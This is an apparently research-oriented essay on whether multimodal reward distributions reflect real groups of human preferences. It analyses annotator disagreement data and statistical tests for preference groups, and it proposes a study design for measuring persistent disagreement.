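Suppose recordings differ in speed and smoothness. The differences are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for speed and 1 for smoothness.

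| How people choose | Variance along speed | Variance along smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 9 | 1 |
| Half always choose the smoother recording and half the less smooth one | 9 | 1 |
| Everyone chooses the smoother recording | 9 | 0.36 |

A population completely divided over smoothness gives the same result as one that chooses at random. When people agree about smoothness, the result changes, but smoothness becomes less prominent. In all three cases the leading direction is speed, which nobody cares about.

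In the anonymous version of the method, the numbers that describe each recording don't depend on the choices either. The encoder learns to give similar numbers to two partly hidden copies of the same recording and different numbers to another recording, so the resulting directions mainly describe how the recordings differ.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that in the earlier work on language models, the first direction follows the majority's preference and the others specialise in particular attributes. If the representation comes from a trained reward model, this could happen with little influence from the choices, because good and bad responses are already very different in that representation.

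The method first makes full use of people's preferences when a new user answers some questions. Each direction and its exact reverse assign a probability to every possible answer, and the method weights each one by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the user's actual answers. If a direction gives each of those answers a probability of 80%, its reverse gives each 20%, so the direction gets four times the weight of its reverse. If a direction is irrelevant and gives every answer 50%, its reverse does too, so the two get equal weight and cancel out.

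Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated users who each cared about one objective. Each new user answered 15 to 250 questions, depending on the task. The first five rows show how accurately each method predicted further choices, and the last two show how often a robot trained on the predicted rewards did what the user wanted.

| Task | Single reward model | VPL | PCA with identities | PCA without identities |
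|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 3 users | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching a goal, 4 users | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Humanoid movement, 5 users | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen, 2 users | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen, 4 users | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Kitchen, 2 users: task success | 27.4% | 36.3% | 83.4% | 33.4% |
| Kitchen, 4 users: task success | 0% | 10.3% | 66.1% | 4.6% |

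Without annotator identities, the method predicted choices well in several tasks, but its kitchen robots usually failed. The robots succeeded far more often when the method used identities. That version trains its encoder to give similar numbers to recordings that the same annotator preferred, so people's choices shape its representation.

The experiments don't include a useful control, which would be to repeat the anonymous experiment with random choices in place of the crowd's. The algebra suggests that the directions would often be almost the same. If so, the good predictions come from the recordings and the new user's answers.

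VPL's scores near 50% in the kitchen suggest that its predictions didn't depend on the user. With two users, its accuracy averaged 63% for one and 38% for the other and varied widely between runs, as if each run had fit only one user's preferences. Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in VPL, but by this they mean runs in which the encoder produced invalid numbers.

### Predicting a person and finding a group

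These methods can predict a person's choices without finding any groups. Poddar and colleagues also ran the bowl task with 100 simulated users, each of whom could rank the five locations in any of the 120 possible orders. VPL predicted their preferences much better than the other methods did, although the population wasn't built from a few groups.

The plots of z are weak evidence of groups too. In the Pets and UltraFeedback experiments, all users of one type followed the same rule, so a working encoder would place them close together. Real people's preferences might vary gradually, with no gaps between types. VPL could still give each person a suitable z, but the researcher would have to choose where to draw any boundary between groups.

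Kim and Kim describe the distribution their flow produces as multi-modal. Its modes are alternative guesses about one user, given a few answers, so they have a different meaning from the modes of a reward distribution. If someone's answers fit both a preference for honesty and a preference for helpfulness, the distribution can have two peaks even though the person has only one set of preferences.

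The PCA directions do not correspond one-to-one to groups either. Kalra and colleagues chose the number of directions by hand, and used only two for the task with four users and four goals. They also trained the method on three of those users and tested it on the fourth, whose goal none of the others shared. After 30 answers from the new user, the anonymous version predicted 94% of that person's other choices.

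## What disagreement in human preference data consists of

A model can find groups with different preferences only if such groups exist among the people who supplied its data. Many preference datasets have one judgement per item, so they can't show whether people disagree about an item. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref (about 10,000 response pairs) have several judgements per item. Wang and colleagues cite both as evidence that people's judgements fall into clusters, but judgements from a few people can look clustered by chance.

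### Clusters among three or four raters

Three to five people rated each HelpSteer2 response from 0 to 4. For 28.20% of responses, the helpfulness ratings fell into what Wang and colleagues call separated clusters. This probably means that at least one score between the lowest and highest ratings went unused, as with ratings of 1, 3 and 3.

A population without any groups could produce the same figure. Suppose that for every response, 5% of people would give a 0, 5% a 1, 20% a 2, 50% a 3 and 20% a 4, a distribution with one peak. The last column shows the expected results when three random people from this population rate each response.

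| Ratings of one response | Helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Correctness, HelpSteer2 | Three raters, one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ by at least 2 points | 43.5% | 42.0% | 43.1% |
| Form separated clusters | 28.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Include both low (0–1) and high (3–4) | 24.3% | 24.2% | 25.2% |

The percentages in this example were chosen to fit the data, so the match doesn't prove that people are like this. A very different population would also fit the cluster figure. If 38% of responses divided people evenly between two distant ratings and everyone agreed about the rest, three raters would include people from both sides of a divided response 75% of the time, which again gives 28%. With so few raters, we can't tell from the share of clustered responses which population we have.

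In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses on a five-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They split on 45.64% of pairs, meaning that at least one person preferred one response overall and at least one preferred the other. This could happen without any lasting difference between people. If everyone leans towards the same response but picks the other one 14% of the time, four people will split on 1 − 0.86⁴ − 0.14⁴, or 45%, of pairs.

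Wang and colleagues also find separated clusters in 37.23% of MultiPref's overall judgements. The middle option on this scale is a tie, so if nobody chooses it, one slight preference for each response may count as two clusters. Only about 11% of pairs have strong preferences on both sides.

On harmlessness, by contrast, all four people gave the same answer for 87.11% of pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the format of the task doesn't create the clusters. It does show that annotators can agree in this format. But if most pairs contain two harmless responses, annotators have little to disagree about, and we can't infer from the figure whether disagreement over helpfulness comes from groups or from noise.

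### How often people contradict themselves

Someone with a 14% error rate would give the same answer twice about 76% of the time. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they gave the same answer less than 76% of the time.

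| First judgement | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some of the other 24 judgements may have changed to a tie rather than to the opposite response. The sample is also tiny, and personalised answers may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. Still, the result makes it plausible that inconsistent individuals produce much of the disagreement in MultiPref. They probably don't produce all of it, since most annotators in the PluriHarms data were more consistent than chance.

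### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the content of the responses to find out why annotators disagreed. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those with only slight preferences or ties. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded what had probably divided the annotators.

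| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
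| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. With 50 pairs per dataset, each share could easily be off by ten percentage points.

These causes have different implications for a reward distribution with two peaks. When a prompt is underspecified, annotators may want the same thing but interpret the request differently. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described itself as a server, and the other imitated the server's command line. Annotators had to guess which the user wanted, so a clarifying question might have removed the disagreement.

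Differences in style are the most common cause of disagreement, and these disagreements could reflect annotators' lasting tastes. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who always prefers short answers would be easy to place in a group. But an annotator might want a short answer about a necklace and a long one about a medical diagnosis, and would then agree with different people on different prompts.

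Disagreements about refusals come closest to a conflict of values. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. Such conflicts matter a great deal for safety, but only about 5% of the disputed pairs involved a direct choice between complying and refusing. In MultiPref, disagreements over two refusals, which can differ in tone or in the help they offer, were more common.

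Errors can also split the ratings. If some annotators notice a false statement and others miss it, the response gets both low and high scores, although everyone would prefer a correct answer. A developer who treated the peak of high scores as a legitimate preference would preserve the mistake of the annotators who missed the false statement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence shows that the responses in a pair usually differ in ways that people could reasonably care about. It is weaker evidence that each annotator has a stable preference, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. People with no fixed preference about length, who would choose differently next week, could also disagree over a long and a short answer.

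### Detecting contested pairs

Ordinary reward models did not clearly distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred each response. The average difference was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied.

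The researchers then used a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement. On the AUROC measure, where random guessing scores 0.5, all the single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. The best distributional models did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but a model scoring 0.65 still ranks a contested pair below an agreed one about a third of the time.

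The better HelpSteer2 model predicts the share of people who would give each of the five ratings. Its measure of disagreement multiplies the predicted shares for the lowest and highest ratings, so the score is high only when both shares are sizable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts ranked as most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were underspecified. The model can therefore help a developer find prompts that need a policy.

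### Does disagreement follow people across prompts?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to the person who gave it and to a survey about that person. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Participants wrote their own prompts, which makes their ratings hard to compare, so Kirk and colleagues searched for opening prompts with nearly the same meaning. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed within such sets, so differences in what they asked don't fully explain the disagreement. But this doesn't show that people who agree on one topic would also agree on another.

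Participants also reported in the survey what they generally valued in a language model. Those answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for particular choices. Kirk and colleagues note that the topic, the models or the design of the task might explain this. The weak correlation could also mean that general preferences are a poor guide to how someone will judge a given response.

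Demographic traits predicted some behaviour. In regressions of conversation topic on traits such as age, gender, religion and region, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Model rankings also varied by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, rankings based on 100 random participants were very noisy, so part of the regional variation may be due to chance.

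Neither result measures how well demographics predict an individual's rating. A separate analysis found that length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores, which seems to conflict with the importance of style in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the models were told to stay within 50 words, so length could not vary much. The regression also estimates one effect for everyone, so opposite tastes would cancel out.

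### A few groups or a continuum

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines more directly how preferences vary. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose one of four responses to each. Three of the responses represented the two ends and the middle of a value scale, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

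Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's choices on each scale. In every country, the averages had a single peak near the middle and a wide spread.

Some of this spread must be random. If a participant saw about seven prompts on each scale and chose among the three responses at random, their average would have a 25% chance of falling below 0.3 or above 0.7. We therefore can't use the width of the distribution to measure how much people really differ.

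The single peak in the survey is more informative, because it counts against two large, sharply opposed groups on these scales. If half of the participants' averages were centred on 0.25 and the other half on 0.75, each half would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and two peaks would be obvious. Two groups centred on 0.4 and 0.6 could still exist, because their averages would overlap and form one peak.

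Kirk and colleagues report a similar result in PRISM. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it is for a language model to reflect people's values, and their ratings were nearly normally distributed, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. In both studies, people seem to vary along a continuum more than they fall into a few separate types. Groups could still exist on narrower issues, such as refusals, or in combinations of preferences that a single scale doesn't capture.

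Nationality was a poor substitute for preference groups. The five countries had very similar distributions, although the same value scales separate countries well in the World Values Survey. That survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that everyday requests bring out fewer national differences. A developer who trained one reward model per country might therefore miss most of the variation, which lies within countries.

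Zhang, Milli and colleagues also released a dataset called Community Alignment, which is better suited to finding groups than most of its predecessors:

| Dataset | Annotators | Judgements per annotator | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 75 (average) | 3–5 |
| MultiPref | 189 | 225 (average) | 4 |
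| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Researchers can detect a split much more reliably with ten people per prompt than with three, and with 67 judgements per person they can check whether the same people agree with each other across prompts.

### Responses that are too alike

Even a deep conflict will not appear in the data if annotators never see responses that differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If the language model offers four secular replies, annotators cannot show which kind they prefer.

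This was common in their tests of 21 language models. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four independently generated responses included a traditional response, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers then tested whether training could pick up a known preference from each kind of data. GPT-4o labelled pairs of responses to PRISM prompts, always choosing the one closer to a given set of values, such as traditional values. Llama models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, expressed those values little more than they had before fine-tuning. Those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won about 70% to 90% of comparisons against the models without fine-tuning. The labels followed the same rule in both cases,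 so the improvement came from the responses.

Similar responses would hide a conflict even from a researcher with unlimited repeated judgements. For example, two equal groups might have exactly opposite tastes and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If each group sees a 4-point gap between two responses, persistent disagreement is 0.93 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the same groups see a gap of only 0.1 between two other responses, it is 0.0025.

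PRISM shows a milder form of this effect. In the first turn of a conversation, participants rated responses from several models. In later turns they rated two responses from the same model, and the scores were closer together.

Researchers can also select pairs that make disagreement more likely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to screen 100 pairs per participant and keep the 15 with the largest differences based on personal information. Figures such as MultiPref's 45.64% therefore depend on how the researchers chose the responses as well as on the annotators.

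### Majority labels

Developers often remove disagreement before training by combining several judgements into one label. The first public releases of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref contained only combined labels, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual judgements. The original HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement, which reduced the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000.

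Majority labels also make the majority preference look stronger than it is. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and three random people vote on each of many similar pairs. A wins the majority in 78% of cases (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority labels learns a score gap of 1.29, instead of the 0.85 it would learn from individual votes. With more voters per pair, the minority would almost disappear from the labels.

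The alternative is to train on the vote shares, but Fang and colleagues point out that this only moves a Bradley–Terry model's two scores closer together. For example, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on every annotator's label in MultiPref instead of the majority label, the model's average confidence in its preferred response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. Its AUROC for detecting contested pairs didn't improve, going from 0.46 to 0.44.

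## How to test whether a mode is a real preference group

A mode corresponds to a preference group only if the same people's scores form it on many prompts. Evidence for that is hard to collect, but easier tests can rule out some modes early. An apparent peak may come from a chance gap between a few scores, or from people who would change their answers if asked again.

### Are there separate peaks?

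The cheapest tests need only a set of scores for one response, which can be draws from a reward model's distribution or ratings from many people. Hartigan's dip test, which dates from 1985, measures how far the scores are from the nearest single-peaked distribution. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the dip is

$$\mathrm{Dip}(F)=\min_{G}\,\max_{x}\,|F(x)-G(x)|$$

where G can be any cumulative distribution with one peak. The largest possible dip is 0.25, which occurs when half of the scores have one value and half have another. With two narrow peaks, the dip is half the smaller peak's share, so a peak with 10% of the scores gives a dip of only 0.05.

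A random sample from a single-peaked distribution also has a small dip. The test therefore compares the observed dip with those of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes as the least favourable case for a single peak. Typical dips shrink as the sample grows, so *Z-Dip* (2025) standardises them to allow one threshold for all sample sizes. If a developer tests 10,000 single-peaked responses at the usual 5% level, up to 500 could seem to have more than one peak. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) therefore allows each test a smaller chance of error when there are more tests.

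Simpler rules can easily find false modes in small samples. Wang and colleagues, for example, looked for gaps among 32 scores per response from their diffusion model. Suppose the model's distribution has one peak, with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 20% for the ratings from 0 to 4. About 16% of samples of 32 would include a 0 but no 1, so they would seem to have two modes. With 320 scores, this would almost never happen. The model produced multiple modes in 37.6% of its outputs for responses on which raters nearly agreed, and chance gaps like these could explain some of them.

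It is easy to draw more scores from a model, and with enough of them the dip test will detect even a trivial dip, so the size of the dip matters as well as its statistical significance. The test also assumes a continuous scale, which is a problem for human ratings. If 100 ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the dip is 0.1 and the test would reject a single peak. It is safer to compare the ratings with ones simulated from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution over the same five points. A researcher who groups continuous scores into bins should also check that the peaks remain when the bins are wider or start at a different point.

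Another approach is to fit one normal curve to the scores, then a mixture of two, and compare the fits. The mixture always fits at least as well because it has five parameters instead of two. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to compare models, corrects for this. With 100 scores, it selects the mixture only if the log-likelihood improves by more than 6.9. But two components don't imply two peaks, since with enough data this comparison would select two components for human height, which has one peak. It can also select two for a single skewed group.

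Finally, a developer can retrain the reward model with different random seeds and subsets of the data. Peaks that move or disappear probably come from training or limited data. Stable peaks may still come from the model's design. For example, the version of the diffusion model trained on comparisons tends to put peaks near +0.5 and −0.5 on every run because its artificial targets are at those values.

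### Do people give the same answer again?

To find out whether disagreement persists, researchers have to ask some people the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues give a short proof that these repeats determine persistent disagreement.

As before, a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If m is one person's average answer, μ is the mean of m across people and persistent disagreement, τ, is its variance. Assume that a person's two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, are independent once we know m. The average product of that person's answers is then m². Averaging over people gives

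$$E[Y_1Y_2]=E[m^2]=\mu^2+\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=E[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2=\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)$$

Persistent disagreement is therefore the covariance of one person's two answers.

It also has a simple form in terms of disagreement rates. The product of two answers is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so its average is one minus twice the chance that they differ. For two answers from the same person, this gives 1 − 2D_same = μ² + τ. For answers from two different people, it gives 1 − 2D_diff = μ². Subtracting one from the other gives

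$$\tau=2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}})$$

Suppose two random people disagree 45% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. Persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.45 − 0.20), or 0.5. The variance of a single answer is 0.9, so lasting differences between people account for a little over half of it.

Consistency within a person and disagreement between people have to be measured on the same questions. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own queries, so the study measured each person's consistency but not how often people disagreed on those same queries.

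In their simulation of this method, Saravanan and colleagues used 250 questions, each with 512 anonymous labels and between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated labels. Estimates for a single question are noisy. With 32 repeated pairs, the standard error in the example above would be about 0.14 from the repeats alone, though an average over many questions would be much more precise. Estimating μ from few anonymous labels and then squaring it also causes bias. With four labels per question, the estimate of τ in the example would be too low by 0.23 on average. Directly comparing labels from pairs of different people avoids this bias.

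### Memory and habit

People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which breaks the independence assumption. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) cites an earlier experiment which estimated that 17% of participants reproduced a previous answer from memory. If everyone chooses at random both times, except for 17% who repeat their first choice, then 41.5% of people contradict themselves instead of 50%. The formula then gives a persistent disagreement of 0.17 when the true value is zero. With the same amount of recall, the example's estimate of 0.5 would correspond to a true value of about 0.42.

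Pombo and colleagues measured how memory affects repeated ratings by giving each of 75 images a short name. Participants rated the beauty of the images, rated them again, and also tried to rate them from the names alone. The differences from the original ratings had almost seven times the variance when participants rated from memory as when they saw the images again. Across the experiments, memory had a large effect when people rated only one image, but with nine or more images, correcting for it changed the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10%. This suggests that hiding repeats among many other questions helps, although a memorable pair of chatbot answers may be harder to forget than a photograph.

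A longer delay also helps, but people's opinions may really change in the meantime. *Test–retest stability of patient experience items* discusses this trade-off for medical surveys.

Habits can also look like persistent disagreement. Suppose everyone always picks the response on the left, and the order of each pair is chosen randomly for each person but stays the same when that person sees the pair again. People then disagree with each other half the time and never contradict themselves, so the formula gives 1, its maximum. If the researcher reverses the order the second time, everyone contradicts themselves and the formula gives −1. A variance can't be negative, so the researcher would know that something was wrong.

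In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were, then later saw repeated pairs in reversed order. They also judged catch items, in which the two responses were identical, and gave the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. This is good evidence that they were paying attention.

When a dataset has no true repeats, researchers sometimes compare a person's answers to similar prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart for more than half of the similar prompts they rated. In PluriHarms the figure was about a third. These figures may overstate inconsistency, since responses to similar prompts can deserve different scores.

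### Letting people choose neither

Annotators also need a way to say that they have no preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked an answer. When both people picked an answer, they agreed fairly well. Without a tie option, some of these disagreements would have looked like opposite preferences.

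If "neither" counts as 0, the covariance of one person's two answers still equals persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats with this option also reveal whether particular people tend to choose it. They propose recording "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers, because a single "neither" option doesn't distinguish them.

Even an accurate measurement of persistent disagreement doesn't show that there are groups. Suppose one population has two equal groups, whose members choose A 79% and 21% of the time. In another, people's chances of choosing A are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In both populations, two random people disagree half of the time and one person contradicts themselves a third of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0.33. Collecting four answers per person hardly helps distinguish the populations, since 44% of people in the first and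 40% in the second split their answers three to one. Asking the same people about other prompts is much more useful than repeating the same one.

### Do the same people agree on new prompts?

A researcher can test whether a group is real by hiding some of each person's answers, using the rest to place the person in a group, and predicting the hidden ones. If the group is real, these predictions should be better than predictions based only on how people answer on average. The test requires many answers from each person and plenty of overlap between the questions that different people answer.

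To test whether a group extends across subjects, the researcher should hide all of a person's answers on one subject and predict them from their answers on other subjects. Hiding only some of them is a weaker test, because someone's choice of a short answer about necklaces may be easy to predict from their choice of a short answer about watches. In the example of car bans and assisted dying, people's positions on car bans would have to predict which peak they belong to on assisted dying.

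When the researcher already knows the true groups, as in a simulation, the adjusted Rand index measures how well a method has recovered them. It starts from the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of people on whom two groupings agree, by putting the pair either together in both groupings or apart in both. The adjustment corrects for the agreement expected by chance among groups of the same sizes:

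$$\text{adjusted Rand index}=\frac{\text{Rand index}-\text{expected Rand index}}{1-\text{expected Rand index}}$$

An adjusted Rand index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose 100 people belong to two groups of 50, and a method places 40 people from each group correctly, or 80% overall. The Rand index is 0.68 and the value expected by chance is 0.50, so the adjusted index is 0.35.

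Correcting the Rand index for chance matters most when groups are unequal. If the true groups have 90 and 10 members, a method that puts everyone in one group places 90% of people correctly and scores 0.82 on the Rand index, but 0 on the adjusted index. Li and colleagues reported only the share of rankings that MoPLEx assigned correctly, which is harder to interpret because the share expected by chance depends on the number and sizes of the groups.

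Real datasets rarely come with known preference groups, and nationality or age is a poor substitute. A researcher can instead group people using half of the prompts, group them again using the other half, and compare the two groupings with the same index. A low value means the groups depend on which prompts people saw.

### Using someone else's profile

A model may predict well without using the person's profile, as happens after posterior collapse. The shuffled-user test checks for this by giving the model another person's profile. If accuracy stays the same, the person's own profile helps no more than someone else's.

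*VISTA* includes this test on three datasets. For the World Values Survey, the test used 848 people from the United States and the United Kingdom whose answers were not used in training. For PrimeX, a US survey, the model predicted opinions on subjects such as medicine and science from 18 answers about abstract beliefs, such as whether the world is safe. Food2D has simulated users with different tastes in food. The table shows how often the model predicted an answer correctly.

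| Data | Person's own profile | Average profile | Another person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, all questions | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| World Values Survey, contested questions | 71.1% | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| PrimeX | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Food2D | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |

Predictions on the World Values Survey were 8.7 points more accurate with a person's own profile than with someone else's (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 9.2), and the gain rose to 16 points on contested questions. On PrimeX the gain was only 2 points, which suggests that a person's general beliefs reveal little about their opinions on particular subjects. Food2D users choose partly at random, so even predictions based on their exact tastes would be right only 66% of the time.

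Comparing each person's profile with the average profile is also useful, because someone else's profile can mislead the model and exaggerate the benefit of the right one. This happened on the World Values Survey, where a person's own profile beat another person's by 8.7 points but beat the average profile by only 6.2. The two people whose profiles are swapped should also have answered the same questions. Otherwise a profile might help by revealing what someone was asked about rather than what they prefer, as could have happened in the federated experiment whose clusters matched two kinds of conversation.

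*VISTA* clearly passes the shuffled-user test, yet its World Values Survey respondents form a smooth gradient without clusters. Passing the test therefore shows that people have lasting preferences that extend across questions, but not that they fall into groups. To test for groups, a researcher can compare a model that places people in two groups with one that places them on a continuous scale. If the continuous model predicts hidden answers clearly better, the two groups leave out real differences between people.

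### Simulated groups and matching controls

A simulation can show whether a method finds real groups and whether it reports groups that don't exist. To test for false groups, the simulation needs a control population that has no groups but produces the same pairwise votes. For two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences, the simplest control is a population whose members choose at random, since both populations split 50/50 on every pair.

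Two more control populations make the simulation more informative. In one, people's tastes vary smoothly and symmetrically around indifference. In the other, each person has firm opinions, but their opinion on one prompt is unrelated to their opinion on the next. All four populations produce 50/50 votes.

| Population | Do people repeat their answers more often than chance? | Do a person's answers predict their answers to other prompts? | Are there separate groups? |
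|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smoothly varying tastes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firm but unrelated opinions | Yes | No | No |
| Random choosers | No | No | No |

A method that reports two clear groups in all four populations is imposing them on the data. The smooth population is the hardest control, because any method set to find two groups can split a continuum in half and still predict people's choices better than an average would.

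The same idea works with real data when several people have judged each pair. For each pair, a researcher randomly reassigns the answers among the people who gave them. This leaves every vote share unchanged but removes any link between a person's answers to different pairs. The researcher repeats the shuffle many times and fits the method to each shuffled dataset. If the groups found in the original data don't predict hidden answers better than those found in the shuffled data, there is no evidence that the original groups describe people.

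Models trained on anonymous comparisons can't pass this test. Without the annotators' names, the shuffled dataset and the original are the same, so the model would produce the same modes from both.

Simulated people are often easier to sort than real ones, because they tend to follow the method's own assumptions. It is worth repeating the simulation with people who make careless mistakes or whose preferences depend on the subject.

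### Why benchmark accuracy can't settle the matter

Standard reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model ranks a correct response above an incorrect one, and they normally use only the mean of each reward distribution. Replacing every distribution with its mean would therefore remove all the modes without changing the result.

The diffusion model of Wang and colleagues averaged 66.2 across standard benchmarks, while a model that can output only a normal curve, which has one peak, averaged 66.1. They also trained language models with different reward models and tested them on MT-Bench, which measures conversational ability. The language model trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for those trained with two reward models that output a single score. This suggests that the diffusion model's mean scores were useful for training, but a better single-score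 model could have had the same effect.

Benchmarks also handle real conflicts poorly. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a benchmark has to leave out the pair or label A correct, so representing the 40% accurately doesn't improve a model's score. A better benchmark would include many people's answers to each question and measure how well a model predicts all of them, including which answers come from the same person.

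### A feasible study

A study of 400 people could apply all of these tests. It would use 120 pairs of responses, 20 on each of six subjects. The subjects should include style and contested moral questions, and the two responses in each pair should differ in a way that people might care about.

| Part of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Different pairs judged by each person | 60, with ten from each subject |
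| Pairs each person judges a second time | 15 |
| Catch pairs with identical responses, per person | 3 |
| People who judge each pair | 200 |
| People who judge each pair twice | 50 on average |

Each person would judge 45 pairs in a first session. A week later they would judge 15 new pairs mixed with 15 from the first session that had their responses in reverse order. For every pair, they could choose either response, say the two are about equally good, or say they can't compare them. They would also rate each response from 0 to 4, because comparisons alone can't show where the peaks in a distribution of scores should be.

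At a minute and a half per pair, this takes about two hours per person. At $14 an hour, the rate paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 400 people would cost about $11,000 before platform fees. The researchers should recruit more than 400, since some won't return for the second session.

For a pair like the one in the worked example, the estimate of persistent disagreement would be accurate to within about 0.24. The average over the 20 pairs on one subject would be accurate to within roughly 0.05, or slightly worse because the same people answer many of the questions. That is enough to identify subjects on which people persistently disagree, but not to measure every pair precisely.

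The researchers would then use each person's 50 answers on five subjects to predict their ten answers on the sixth, and repeat this for each subject. They would compare four sets of predictions, each based on one of the following: the person's group, a continuous profile, the average person, or another person's profile. They should also run the whole analysis on shuffled data, and decide in advance how large a difference would count as success.

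Researchers would first group people by their answers on other subjects, so that the ratings under test play no part in forming the groups. They would then use a reward model trained on separate data. For each response where the model predicts a reward distribution with two peaks, they would check whether members of different groups mostly rate the response near different peaks. If the groups rate it alike, the peaks don't represent them, even if the groups are real.

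A study of this size would still miss small minorities. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 20 members in the study, and only ten of them would judge any given pair. A developer concerned about a particular minority would have to recruit more of its members.
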